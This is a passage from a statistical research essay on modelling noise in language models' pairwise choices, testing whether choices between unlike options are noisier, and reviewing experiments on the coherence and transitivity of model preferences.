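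A model with correlated errors can still be fitted to pairwise comparisons, but the estimates can be misleading. In simulations by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, fitting to pairs produced correlated estimates even when the data had no correlations. When correlations were present, the estimates could depend on the starting values of the search. They also gave each fitted model a simulated person's ranking of four items and had it predict that person's choice between two others. With equal means and strong correlations, predictions from the model fitted to pairs were correct 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 79 percent for a model fitted to choices among three items.

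Fitting unidentified correlations also hurt predictions on real data. On ratings of Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings each, the correlated model fitted to pairs predicted 56 percent of choices, while a simple model with no correlations predicted 61 percent. Fitting a free covariance matrix to a language model's pairwise choices could likewise produce worse predictions and correlations that mean little.

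### Best-of-three questions

As a remedy, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues propose asking which of three options is best. They prove that the three-way choice probabilities uniquely determine the means and the covariance matrix, up to the conventions.

Suppose a researcher has adjusted two money options and a period of health until every pair splits 50-50. The pairwise choices then can't be used to learn about the noise. If the errors are independent and equally large, each option should win a three-way question a third of the time. If the errors on the two money options have a correlation of 0.90 and the error on health is independent of both, health should win 45 percent of the time and each money option 27.5 percent, because the money options tend to do well or badly together and so split their wins. With 200 answers, the difference between 45 and 33 percent is about 3.5 standard errors.

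Health would also win 45 percent of the time if its errors were independent but about 4.4 times as large as those on each money option. The reverse question, with one money option and two health options, separates the two explanations. Money should win 45 percent of the time under the correlated model, but only about 26 percent if health options have larger independent errors. As with pairwise choices, the researcher needs at least two options in each category.

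In the general proof, the differences $U_x - U_y$ and $U_y - U_w$ are two sides of a triangle, and $U_x - U_w$ is the third. The length of each side is the noise of that pair, and the angles represent the correlations between the differences. Pairwise choices give the three z-values but not the angles, which come from the probabilities of the six possible rankings of the three options. A triangle's angles determine its proportions, so the researcher learns the three noises up to a common unit and can multiply each by its z-value to get the utility gaps. Triangles that share a side must give it the same length, which puts all the options on one scale.

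The ranking probabilities follow from ordinary choices, since

$$P(x \text{ above } y \text{ above } w) = P(y \text{ beats } w) - P(y \text{ is the best of the three}).$$

This assumes that adding $x$ to the question leaves the utilities of $y$ and $w$ unchanged. If $y$ wins the three-way question more often than it beats $w$ alone, the formula gives a negative probability and the assumption has failed. He and Natenzon caution that a new option can make an existing one more popular in an individual's choices, so this is worth checking for language models too. Three options can appear in six orders in the prompt, and the researcher should use all of them.

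The number of questions required is less clear. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that it has to grow roughly with the square of the number of options, and describe a method whose requirement grows at about that rate. But their guarantee also includes a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is at most the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Even for three equally good independent options, $\gamma$ is at most 1/6, so the factor exceeds $10^{18}$. The guarantee therefore gives no usable sample size, and a simulation of the planned study would be a better guide.

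### Several answers from one attempt

Psychologists have long estimated covariances from pairwise comparisons by having each person compare all the pairs. Tsai and Böckenholt point out in *Two-level linear paired comparison models* that such data contain information about how people differ as well as about average preferences. If people who prefer $a$ to $b$ usually also prefer $a'$ to $b$, the errors on $a$ and $a'$ are positively correlated. According to Cattelan, Tsai showed that this design needs $n+2$ constraints, the same as the number of conventions counted above. The covariance matrix is still determined only up to those conventions. In *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment*, Tsai sorts covariance structures into equivalence classes whose members fit equally well.

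Separate calls to a language model don't provide this information because each answer comes from a fresh draw. A researcher could imitate the psychologists' design by putting several questions in one prompt. Suppose $a$, $a'$ and $b$ are evenly matched. If the two money options have a correlation of 0.90, the answers to "$a$ or $b$" and "$a'$ or $b$" should favor the same category 90 percent of the time. With independent, equally large errors the figure would be 67 percent, and with separate calls it is 50 percent either way. However, the first answer is in the model's context when it gives the second, so a tendency toward consistency would make the answers look as if they share errors.

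### Three restricted forms

Most existing data consist of separate pairwise choices, so a correlated-error model needs some structure linking the pairs. Requiring only transitive choices is not enough. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that strong stochastic transitivity allows accurate estimates as the number of options grows, but that the moderate and weak forms "do not permit meaningful estimation". Repeating a question gives the choice probability for that pair but too little information about the others.

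The three forms below each add a few parameters to the own-variance model:

| Form | Squared noise of $x$ and $y$ | No effect if | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shock per category | $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$, plus $\tau_j^2 + \tau_k^2$ if the categories $j$ and $k$ differ | every $\tau$ is 0 | one per category (one in total if there are two categories) |
| Noise that depends on dissimilarity | $(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2)\,e^{2b\,d(x,y)}$ | $b = 0$ | 1 |
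| Random weights on $k$ attributes | $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (u(x)-u(y))'\,W\,(u(x)-u(y))$ | $W = 0$ | $k(k+1)/2$ |

**Shared shock per category.** At each choice, every option in category $k$ gains or loses the same random amount, with variance $\tau_k^2$. The shock cancels between two options of one category and adds $\tau_j^2 + \tau_k^2$ to the squared noise between categories. In the block, each option has an independent variance of 0.5, and the two shock variances must add up to 9.24. With two categories, only that sum can be estimated, but with three or more, each category's shock variance can be. He and Natenzon show that the nested logit, a standard model in economics, works similarly, with a noise of 1 for pairs from different groups and $\lambda_k \le 1$ for pairs within group $k$. To fit the block, $\lambda_k$ would have to be about 0.31.

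This form does not allow for degrees of dissimilarity. If money and health have large shocks, money and store vouchers can be easy to compare only if the researcher puts them in the same category.

**Noise that depends on dissimilarity.** With equal variances, the formula in the table reduces to

$$s(x,y) = s_0\, e^{b\,d(x,y)},$$

where $d(x,y)$ is the dissimilarity score that the researcher fixed before collecting any choices. Each additional unit of dissimilarity multiplies the noise by $e^b$. If pairs within a category score 0 and pairs across categories score 1, the block gives $b = \ln 3.2 \approx 1.16$. A value of zero means no effect, and a negative value means that unlike options are easier to compare, so the test can come out either way. This makes it the most direct test of the hypothesis.

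One drawback is that some values of $b$ do not correspond to any normal model. In a normal model, pair noise is a distance and obeys the triangle inequality, so the noise between two options cannot exceed the sum of their noises with a third. Suppose $y$ lies halfway between $x$ and $w$, one unit of dissimilarity from each. If noise triples with each unit, the noise between $x$ and $w$ is three times the noise between $x$ and $y$, but the triangle inequality allows at most twice. After fitting, the researcher can check all the options together. Let $S$ be the matrix of squared pair noises and $J = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}'/n$. Some covariance matrix produces these noises exactly when $-\tfrac12 JSJ$ has no negative eigenvalue.

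The alternative $s_0(1 + b\,d)$, with $b \ge 0$, satisfies the triangle inequality whenever $d$ does, but it cannot represent noise that falls steadily as dissimilarity increases.

**Random weights on attributes.** Here each option is a list of attributes $u(x)$, such as dollars received and days of good health. The model draws a new set of weights $w$ at each choice, and the utility of $x$ is $w \cdot u(x)$ plus an independent error. If the weights have covariance matrix $W$, the variance of the difference between two options, before adding the independent errors, is

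$$(u(x)-u(y))'\,W\,(u(x)-u(y)).$$

For example, let the weights on money and health each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and let them vary independently. Compare 10 units of money with 9 units of money, and then with 9 units of health. The utility gap is 1 both times. The noise between the two sums of money is 0.1, so the larger sum practically always wins. Between money and health the noise is $0.1\sqrt{10^2 + 9^2} \approx 1.35$, and money wins 77 percent of the time. (Varying weights can also be read as incomplete preferences, a reading that needs an argument of its own.)

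Independent errors still matter in this form. Without them, the z-value between any two sums of money is the mean weight divided by its standard deviation, however close the two sums are. Echenique and Tserenjigmid make a related distinction between two kinds of noise in choices between lotteries. Noise added independently to each lottery's utility sometimes leads a person to choose a plainly worse lottery, but variation in the utility function itself never does. If a language model occasionally takes $900 over $1,000, random weights alone are unlikely to explain it.

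A researcher who can't list the attributes can estimate them from the choices, using the factor models or "wandering vector" models that Cattelan describes. For a dissimilarity test, attributes listed in advance are safer because no dimension can be added just to fit an odd pair. In *Random Choice and Differentiation*, He and Natenzon give conditions under which choices among options with known attributes come from random weights on those attributes. Three of these conditions involve only choices between pairs.

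Changing the stakes can distinguish random weights from a shared shock. Suppose the researcher doubles both amounts in the example, to 20 units of money and 18 of health. If utility is proportional to the amount, the utility gap doubles. Under pure random weights the noise doubles too, and money is still chosen 77 percent of the time. Under a shared shock of fixed size the noise stays the same, and money is chosen 93 percent of the time.

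### Comparing the models

The main comparison is between the own-variance model and the same model with a dissimilarity effect. The researcher should also fit the equal-noise model to see how much the separate variances contribute. All three models should include a position term and the coin-flip parameter described earlier.

1. **Hold out whole pairs.** Score each model by its log-likelihood on held-out pairs, as before, and give every group of pairs a similar mix of categories and utility gaps. Every option must still appear in enough of the remaining pairs to determine its variance.
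2. **Simulate data with no effect.** Take the fitted equal-noise model and generate artificial answers for the same pairs, with the same number of repetitions. Run the whole analysis on them, and repeat this 1,000 times. The share of artificial data sets that seem to show a dissimilarity effect is the false-positive rate. Then do the same with the fitted own-variance model.
3. **Shuffle the dissimilarities.** Refit the model many times with the scores reassigned at random, and see how often the estimate of $b$ is as large as the real one.
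4. **Resample the options.** Refit the model to resampled options, as described earlier for blocks, to get a confidence interval for $b$.

The gain in log-likelihood may be small even when the effect is real. Suppose the noise is 1.25 times as large across categories as within them. For a cross-category pair with a z-value of 0.8, the true choice probability is 0.79, but a model that used the within-category noise would predict 0.84. Its log-likelihood would be lower by about 0.01 per answer, or about 5 over 500 answers. An effect of this size is therefore detectable only if many pairs contribute to it.

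Simulating from the own-variance model is important because it is the more plausible alternative. If health options are noisier than money options and the analysis estimates the variances badly, it can produce a positive $b$ from data with no dissimilarity effect. The equal-noise simulation would miss this. If either simulation gives a false-positive rate well above 5 percent, the researcher should replace the standard cutoff with one from the simulations. With 1,000 simulations, a rate of 5 percent has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

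The researcher should shuffle the options' labels, so that each option takes over all the scores of another, rather than shuffle individual pairs. An option that is unlike all the others has high scores in all its pairs, and shuffling the pairs separately would destroy this pattern. The test needs enough options. Four options can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so the smallest possible p-value from a single block of four is 1/3. Ten options can be divided into two categories of five in 126 ways, which allows a p-value as small as 0.008.

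Resampling options within each category is best because it keeps every category in the sample. An option drawn twice creates a pair with itself, which has no data and should be dropped. The interval then reflects how much the result would change with other options from the same categories. It does not cover other categories, so a study of only money and health cannot show that the effect extends to other kinds of goods.

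### Which transitivity failures each model allows

Transitivity checks need no fitting, but each one excludes only certain models.

**Every normal model satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.** The option with the higher mean is chosen more than half the time. The covariances affect only the noise, so they cannot change this.

**The equal-noise model also satisfies the strong form.** If $x$ usually beats $y$ and $y$ usually beats $w$, the gap between $x$ and $w$ is the largest of the three, and with equal noise the largest gap gives the highest probability. When noise differs between pairs, as it does for $a$, $a'$ and $b$ in the block, the largest gap need not give the highest probability.

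**Correlated errors guarantee the moderate form.** Suppose again that $x$ usually beats $y$ and $y$ usually beats $w$, with utility gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$ and noises $s_1$ and $s_2$. The noise between $x$ and $w$ is at most $s_1 + s_2$, so the z-value for $x$ against $w$ is at least $(g_1+g_2)/(s_1+s_2)$. This fraction lies between $g_1/s_1$ and $g_2/s_2$, so it is at least as large as the smaller one.

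| Model | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-noise | must hold | must hold | must hold |
| Own-variance | can fail | must hold | must hold |
| Correlated errors | can fail | must hold | must hold |
| Pair noise that breaks the triangle inequality | can fail | can fail | must hold |
| Mixture of several rankings | can fail | can fail | can fail |

The fourth row comes from another theorem by He and Natenzon. Without the triangle inequality, a utility gap divided by pair noise can produce any set of choice probabilities that satisfies weak transitivity. The last row includes models like the one Chawla and colleagues propose. If the rankings $x \succ y \succ w$, $y \succ w \succ x$ and $w \succ x \succ y$ are equally likely, then $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $w$ and $w$ beats $x$, each two thirds of the time.

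The own-variance and correlated-error models have the same entries in the table, so a violation of strong transitivity is not evidence of a dissimilarity effect. Distinguishing the two models requires the four-option block or fitting both. Scores for overall rationality can't distinguish them either, because the measure in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) gives the highest possible score to every model that satisfies moderate transitivity, with or without correlations.

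Passing a check means more when there are more options. He and Natenzon count the possible rankings of the choice probabilities. With three options, two thirds of the rankings that satisfy weak transitivity also satisfy the moderate form, but with five options, fewer than 1 in 17 do. Weak transitivity also becomes more restrictive as options are added. By the formula in Si's paper, 6 of the 8 possible patterns of pairwise winners among three options have no cycles, compared with 120 of 1,024 among five.

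Sampling error can make a transitive model look cyclic. If three options are equally good, the majority answers will form a cycle about a quarter of the time, however often the researcher repeats the questions. A cycle is evidence of intransitivity only if all three majorities are clearly above one half. Si's test accounts for this by measuring how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest frequencies that the model allows. The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable here because the set of allowed frequencies has edges and corners, so Si uses a modified version.

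If a clear cycle remains when the researcher analyzes each wording and option order separately, no choice of variances or correlations will reproduce it. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) models the log-odds of every pair directly, without a ranking, and assumes only that the table of log-odds has an approximately simple (low-rank) structure. In its best model of matches in the video game StarCraft II, more than 70 percent of sets of three players violated strong stochastic transitivity. Such a model can predict a language model's choices, but it has no utility gaps, and so no pair noise to compare with dissimilarity.

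## What existing experiments show

A brief search found no study that directly relates a language model's choice noise to how dissimilar the options are. Several experiments provide indirect evidence by testing whether a model's choices fit a single utility scale. Noise that varies between pairs of options would worsen the fit, but so would other factors.

### Value ladders

Ajayi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this test. They took 100 outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and turned each into a value ladder, a set of seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. The original outcome is in the middle, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions by changing a single property. One ladder in their slides is about ten minutes of human happiness. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, the middle one is "A human is happy for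 ten minutes", and the top one is a happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

One study tested 16 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 in three sizes and Claude Opus 4.6, with and without reasoning. In some questions, the model chose between two steps of the same ladder. It saw every pair of steps in both orders, giving 42 answers per ladder, and on average it picked the better step 97.3 percent of the time.

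The other questions paired each step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, with 20 answers per pair at temperature 0. For each ladder and outside statement, the seven choice probabilities form a curve. If the model's values are consistent, the curve should never dip, because improving an option shouldn't make the model less likely to pick it. On average, only 59.5 percent of the curves had no dip. The slides show a curve that dips twice, from GLM-4.5's choices between steps of the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death.

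These results look like the example of the child choosing between a bicycle and a pony. The models ranked happiness options against each other almost perfectly, but chose erratically between happiness and an alligator. Larger noise in comparisons of unlike options would produce this pattern, but so would several other mechanisms.

### Other explanations for the dips

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because the 97.3 percent is a share of single answers, while a curve counts as coherent only if all six of its upward steps hold. If each step held 97.3 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 85 percent of curves would have no dip. All-or-nothing scoring also gives a low figure within ladders. Across the 15 configurations with results, the models answered all 42 questions correctly on 817 of 1,500 ladders, or 54 percent.

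Dominance could also explain the contrast, as it could in Shubatt and Yang's phone plans, even if difference in kind plays no role. Strong happiness is plainly better than mild happiness, whereas choosing between happiness and an alligator involves only tradeoffs.

Chance also produces dips. If a model has a true probability of 0.5 of picking each of two neighboring steps over the outside statement, and it gives 20 independent answers for each step, it will pick the better step less often than the worse one 44 percent of the time. The paper's example of a coherent curve climbs from 0.10 to 0.90 over the seven steps. A model with exactly those probabilities would show at least one dip in more than half of experiments.

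At a temperature of 0, though, the 20 answers amount to only about two independent answers. If small features of the wording settle each of those two like a coin flip, the better step falls behind 31 percent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues describe two checks that could separate chance dips from real ones, a bootstrap and a count of the dips too large for sampling error, but report no results from either. Both checks would treat the 20 answers as independent and so understate the role of chance here.

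The wording changes a lot between steps. The original happiness statement has 7 words, the step below it 22 and the top step 41. GLM-4.5's two dips occur at the change from the long third step to the short original and at the start of the top step. One example is weak evidence, but every ladder has an original statement in the middle and generated text on either side. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 candidate ladders, 9 passed at every step, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check.

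A model whose choices don't depend on the ladder can also do well on a score based on dips. If a model always picks the outside statement, its curve is flat at zero and counts as coherent. The table below gives the share of curves without a dip and the share with a statistically significant upward trend, for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning.

| Model | No dip, reasoning off | No dip, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
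|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning reduced dips in five of the six models, most in the smallest GPT-5.4 model, and increased them in GLM-4.5. It also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend in all six, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from curves that became flat. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score in the study, but at least 22 percent of its curves had neither a dip nor a significant trend.

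The base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text, had the lowest score. Only 10.1 percent of its curves had no dip, though 87.4 percent had a significant upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model from its next-token probabilities. These almost never tie, so even the slightest fall would count as a dip, whereas shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 often tie. Without this model, the average share of curves without a dip is 62.8 percent.

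### Differences between categories

The share of curves without a dip varied a lot between kinds of outcome. Without reasoning, it averaged 38 percent for ladders about personal freedom, 40 percent for religion and 68 percent for life and species. With reasoning, the averages were 39, 43 and 89 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning ranged from 43 percent on religion to 93 percent on life and species.

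Ajayi and colleagues argue that these differences rule out simple noise because it should affect all categories equally. They suggest that the models reproduce disagreements about religion and freedom in their training text. But noise causes dips only where choices are close. If the models value saving lives far above most of the outside statements, those curves will be flat at the top however noisy the comparisons are. Some kinds of outcome may also produce noisy choices whatever they are compared with, as in the own-variance model. The categories are also small, with one ladder for religion, three for personal freedom, and four for life and species.

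Dissimilarity was never a variable in the study. All 30 outside statements come from other categories, and Ajayi and colleagues did not measure how far each one is from each ladder. Their design could still support a direct test. To check that a better step raises the chance of being chosen, they fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,(t-4) + \gamma_c$$

to each ladder, where $p$ is the probability that the model picks the ladder option, $t$ is the step from 1 to 7 and $\gamma_c$ allows for how hard outside statement $c$ is to beat. The fitted models predicted held-out choices well, so the steps clearly matter. The slope $\beta$ corresponds to the utility gained per step divided by the pair noise, and it is the same for all 30 statements. If noise grows with dissimilarity, the slope should be shallower against statements that are less like the ladder. A researcher could replace $\beta$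 with $\beta e^{-b\,d}$, where $d$ is the dissimilarity between ladder and statement, and test whether $b$ is above zero.

This version of the test has two advantages over comparing pairs within a ladder with pairs across ladders. It avoids the nearly unanimous choices within ladders, and it can separate dissimilarity from the noise of single options because it compares every statement with every ladder. A statement that is noisy in itself would flatten the curves of all 100 ladders, while dissimilarity would flatten only the curves of ladders unlike the statement. The test would need answers at a temperature of 1, or next-token probabilities. The original experiment cost about $2,750 for all 16 configurations, so a second run would not be expensive.

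*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar design and a similar ambiguity. Eight models faced six kinds of tradeoff, in which one option earned the most points and the intensity of a competing consideration varied. Choices changed with the intensity to a statistically significant degree in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. In the other 25, the model may have chosen erratically, or it may have had a firm preference that none of the tested intensities could change. Only 15 of the 23 had an estimated switching point within the tested range of 0 to 10, and one estimate was 68.83.

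### Several rankings instead of one

Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a language model chooses inconsistently because it has several rankings of the same options, each consistent in itself, and each answer follows one of them. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life.

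They first tested whether one ranking would be enough. For three items in order of their average win rates, with $x$ at the top and $w$ at the bottom, they measured how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity:

$$\max\bigl(\max(p(x,y),\,p(y,w)) - p(x,w),\; 0\bigr).$$

If the choice probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8 for the two smaller comparisons and 0.7 for the largest, the shortfall is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. To estimate how much shortfall sampling error alone would produce, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve in which the choice probability depends only on the difference between two items' average win rates. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and compared the average shortfall in the simulations with the average in the real answers. They used average win rates in place of utilities, an approximation that works best when the utilities are close together.

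The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every case. With wording and order held constant, the excess ranged from 0.0002 (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) to 0.092 (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas). The largest excess means the direct comparison fell short by an extra 9 percentage points on average.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the choices. But a failure of strong transitivity counts only against the equal-noise model. To rule out the own-variance and correlated-error models too, the choices would have to violate a condition those models imply, such as weak transitivity.

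The paper contains one clear candidate for such a violation. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete, the last by a wide margin. No Thurstonian model can produce this cycle. However, 50 items form 19,600 sets of three, some of which will look like cycles by chance, and Chawla and colleagues do not report how often weak transitivity fails beyond what sampling error would cause. A second statistic, which they report alongside the shortfall, is zero only when log-odds add up exactly along a chain. That condition is stricter than strong transitivity, so a nonzero value doesn't show that weak transitivity fails.

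### How the mixture model works

Their alternative is a mixture model, which describes each answer in steps.

1. The model draws one of up to five rankings, where ranking $k$ has probability $\pi_k$.
2. With probability $\alpha_k$ it ignores the ranking and flips a coin.
3. Otherwise it chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, a logistic counterpart of the equal-noise model, using the scores $\theta_{xk}$ and $\theta_{yk}$ that ranking $k$ gives to the two options.

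The choice probability is the average over the rankings:

$$p(x,y) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{xk}-\theta_{yk})}}\right].$$

Chawla and colleagues report the effective number of rankings in each fit, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. On the car dilemmas, it was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.57 for human participants. The main human ranking, with 59 percent of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Another, with 26 percent, favors sparing doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the main human one.

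The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most combinations of model and task. It improved predictions most for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all for cities and jokes.

### Mixtures and noise between unlike options

A mixture of rankings can produce the pattern that the dissimilarity hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model always prefers more money to less and more health to less, but ranks all the money options above all the health options on 70 percent of its attempts and does the reverse on the other 30 percent. It will be consistent within each category and will pick money over health 70 percent of the time, even if the money option improves slightly. The correlated-error model with a shared shock per category describes nearly the same behavior, since each value of the shock gives its own ranking of the options.

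So the mixture model's success is compatible with larger noise between unlike options. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate correlated noise from several rankings unless the analyst models the covariances explicitly. They did not fit a model with correlated errors or one with a separate variance for each item.

Some of their results suggest that such models are worth fitting. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to a single ranking. Strong transitivity still failed in all eight, with an excess shortfall between 0.011 and 0.077. These include OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had one of the larger excesses in the study. The mixture did not capture the cause of these violations, and noise that differs between items or pairs is an obvious candidate.

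The city task shows how one noisy item can make a model appear to have several rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in its main ranking and third in two others, which together had 41 percent of the weight. Sets of three that included Denver violated strong transitivity 13.8 percent of the time, compared with an average of 5.7 percent. An item whose position varies this much regardless of the alternative has a large variance of its own. All the options were cities and the question had a factual answer, so differences in kind between the options did not cause this variation.

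Effective numbers close to 5 may also be unreliable, because the fit allowed at most 5. In simulations by Chawla and colleagues, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

The car dilemmas might allow a direct test of dissimilarity without new data. Each item combines a type of person with the state of the crossing signal, so some pairs differ only in the signal while others differ in age, profession and signal. The number of differing features measures dissimilarity independently of the choices, and the models answered each of the 1,225 pairs repeatedly. A researcher could fit the own-variance model to these answers and check whether adding the number of differing features improves its predictions.

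*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* offers a weaker hint of the same kind. It fits a Thurstonian model separately to four groups of outcomes for each of seven language models, so it compares outcomes only within a group. The fitted utilities predicted 98.6 percent of held-out choices about saving people of different religions, 93.7 percent for animal species, 93.4 percent for nationalities and 92.1 percent for policy proposals. The policies are the least alike, since the other three groups repeat one sentence about lives saved with a different name. But accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points lower for policies than for nationalities, and it depends on the gaps between utilities as well as on noise.

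### Two tests of transitivity

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles like those Tversky used. Each gamble had a prize and a chance of winning it, and the gambles came in five sets of five. The models compared every pair within each set in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices.

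They tested whether the choices satisfied weak transitivity and whether some mixture of rankings could produce them. Under the second condition, if $x$ beats $y$ 90 percent of the time and $y$ beats $w$ 90 percent of the time, both must happen together on at least 80 percent of attempts, so $x$ must beat $w$ at least 80 percent of the time. All Thurstonian models satisfy this condition because the utilities drawn on each attempt rank the options.

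Song and colleagues calculated 600 Bayes factors, each comparing how well the data fit a transitive model and an unrestricted one. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, 10 against the mixture model and 1 against weak transitivity. All 11 came from model versions tuned for chat or instructions, and 7 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question gave the odds as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign.

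Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would split every pair evenly, and even splits are compatible with a mixture of rankings. The results for their base models consistently favored the mixture, which could reflect either this habit or a genuine mixture. All the options were gambles with similar odds and prizes, so the study cannot compare similar pairs with dissimilar ones.

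Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) examined the opposite case in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, where the two options in every pair are of different kinds. They used seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness, liberty and physical care. Each question described violations of two of the principles and asked which was worse. They sorted the descriptions into six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gives 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each of five models, or 60 sets in all. They read the probabilities from the models' next-token distributions, with reasoning turned off.

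Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak transitivity, far more than expected by chance, since only about 1 in 400 random patterns of winners among seven options has no cycle. Only 8 sets followed one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets were compatible with a mixture of rankings.

In the other 47 sets, no combination of means, variances and correlations can reproduce the 21 probabilities exactly, so the correlated-error model fails along with the simpler ones. But the test allows no margin for error, and each probability comes from a single wording in a single order.

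A fixed push toward the first option can break transitivity on its own. Suppose $w$ is better than $y$ by a z-value of 0.3, $y$ is better than $x$ by 0.3, and $w$ is better than $x$ by 0.6, and the push adds 0.5 to whichever option comes first. If the prompts show $x$ before $y$, $y$ before $w$ and $x$ before $w$, then $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $w$, both by 0.2, but $w$ still beats $x$ by 0.1. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level in this study, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or the violations found.

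When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture condition. They call this an artifact of averaging, because the averaged ranking usually matched none of the individual ones. Averaging can produce a consistent ranking that no single set has, but it also cancels a bias toward the first option. Averaging the z-values across the two option orders, separately for each severity level, would show how much of the improvement comes from removing that bias.

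Wasson and colleagues did not pair violations of the same principle, so they could not check whether a choice between two disloyal acts varies less than one between a disloyal act and an unfair one. Such pairs would be easy to add using their materials. A severe and a mild violation of loyalty and a severe and a mild violation of fairness would form a four-option block, and human severity ratings already give the expected order within each principle.

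### Stated payments and stated exchanges

Ford and colleagues asked models for prices instead of choices. They checked whether the payments a model gave for single items matched the price changes it gave for pairs of offers.

Suppose that in the model's output, the person would pay at most $420 for a flight that costs $360, and at most $300 for a flight that costs $220. The first flight leaves the person $60 better off and the second $80, so the two would be equally good if the second cost $20 more. If the price change the model gives for making them equal differs from $20 by more than random error, a single utility scale cannot account for its answers.

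Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each answered 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms 15 times. Ford and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer in 48 cases per model. The answers differed by more than random error in 41.7 percent of cases for Qwen 3.6 27B, the most consistent model by this measure, and in 87.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. In between 2.1 and 12.5 percent of cases, the difference clearly reversed which offer was better.

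Even the best single set of utilities left an average error of 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotel rooms. Ford and colleagues caution that the comparison is not controlled, because the three kinds of item had different sets of questions.

These persistent errors shift the apparent utility gap, whereas pair noise is variation around the gap. They would still affect a noise test. If the effective gap between money and health depends on which money option is in the question, the change in z-value from improving that option will be wrong, and so will the noise estimate.

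One part of the study touches on distance between options. Ford and colleagues tested whether the stated difference between two offers equals the sum of the stated differences along a path of intermediate offers. The two differed by more than random error in 6.2 to 68.8 percent of cases. In a small supplementary test, they split four changes to a single feature, such as a longer flight, into increasing numbers of steps. For all six models, the average discrepancy was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2.

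If errors shrank in proportion to the distance between offers, splitting the path into smaller steps should not increase the total error. The result therefore suggests that comparisons between very similar offers still have a fair amount of error. That would limit how much less noisy choices between similar options could be than choices between dissimilar ones, at least for stated prices. Four paths are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and Ford and colleagues do not claim a general law.

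### What each study varied

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Ajayi and colleagues | How good one option was, in seven steps, against 30 fixed outside statements | Whether curves flatten as the outside statement becomes less like the ladder |
| *Beyond Mimicry* | The intensity of one consideration in six tradeoffs | Any comparison of alike and unlike options |
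| Chawla and colleagues | Items within four tasks, wording and order | Separate variances, correlated errors, and whether violations increase with dissimilarity |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Outcomes within four groups | Choices between outcomes from different groups |
| Song and colleagues | The odds and prizes of similar gambles, and the question format | Options other than gambles |
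| Wasson and colleagues | Moral principle, severity and order | Choices between two violations of the same principle, and other wordings |
| Ford and colleagues | The type of question about the same items | Repeated forced choices, and comparisons between flights, apartments and hotel rooms |

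## What the pattern would say about incomplete preferences

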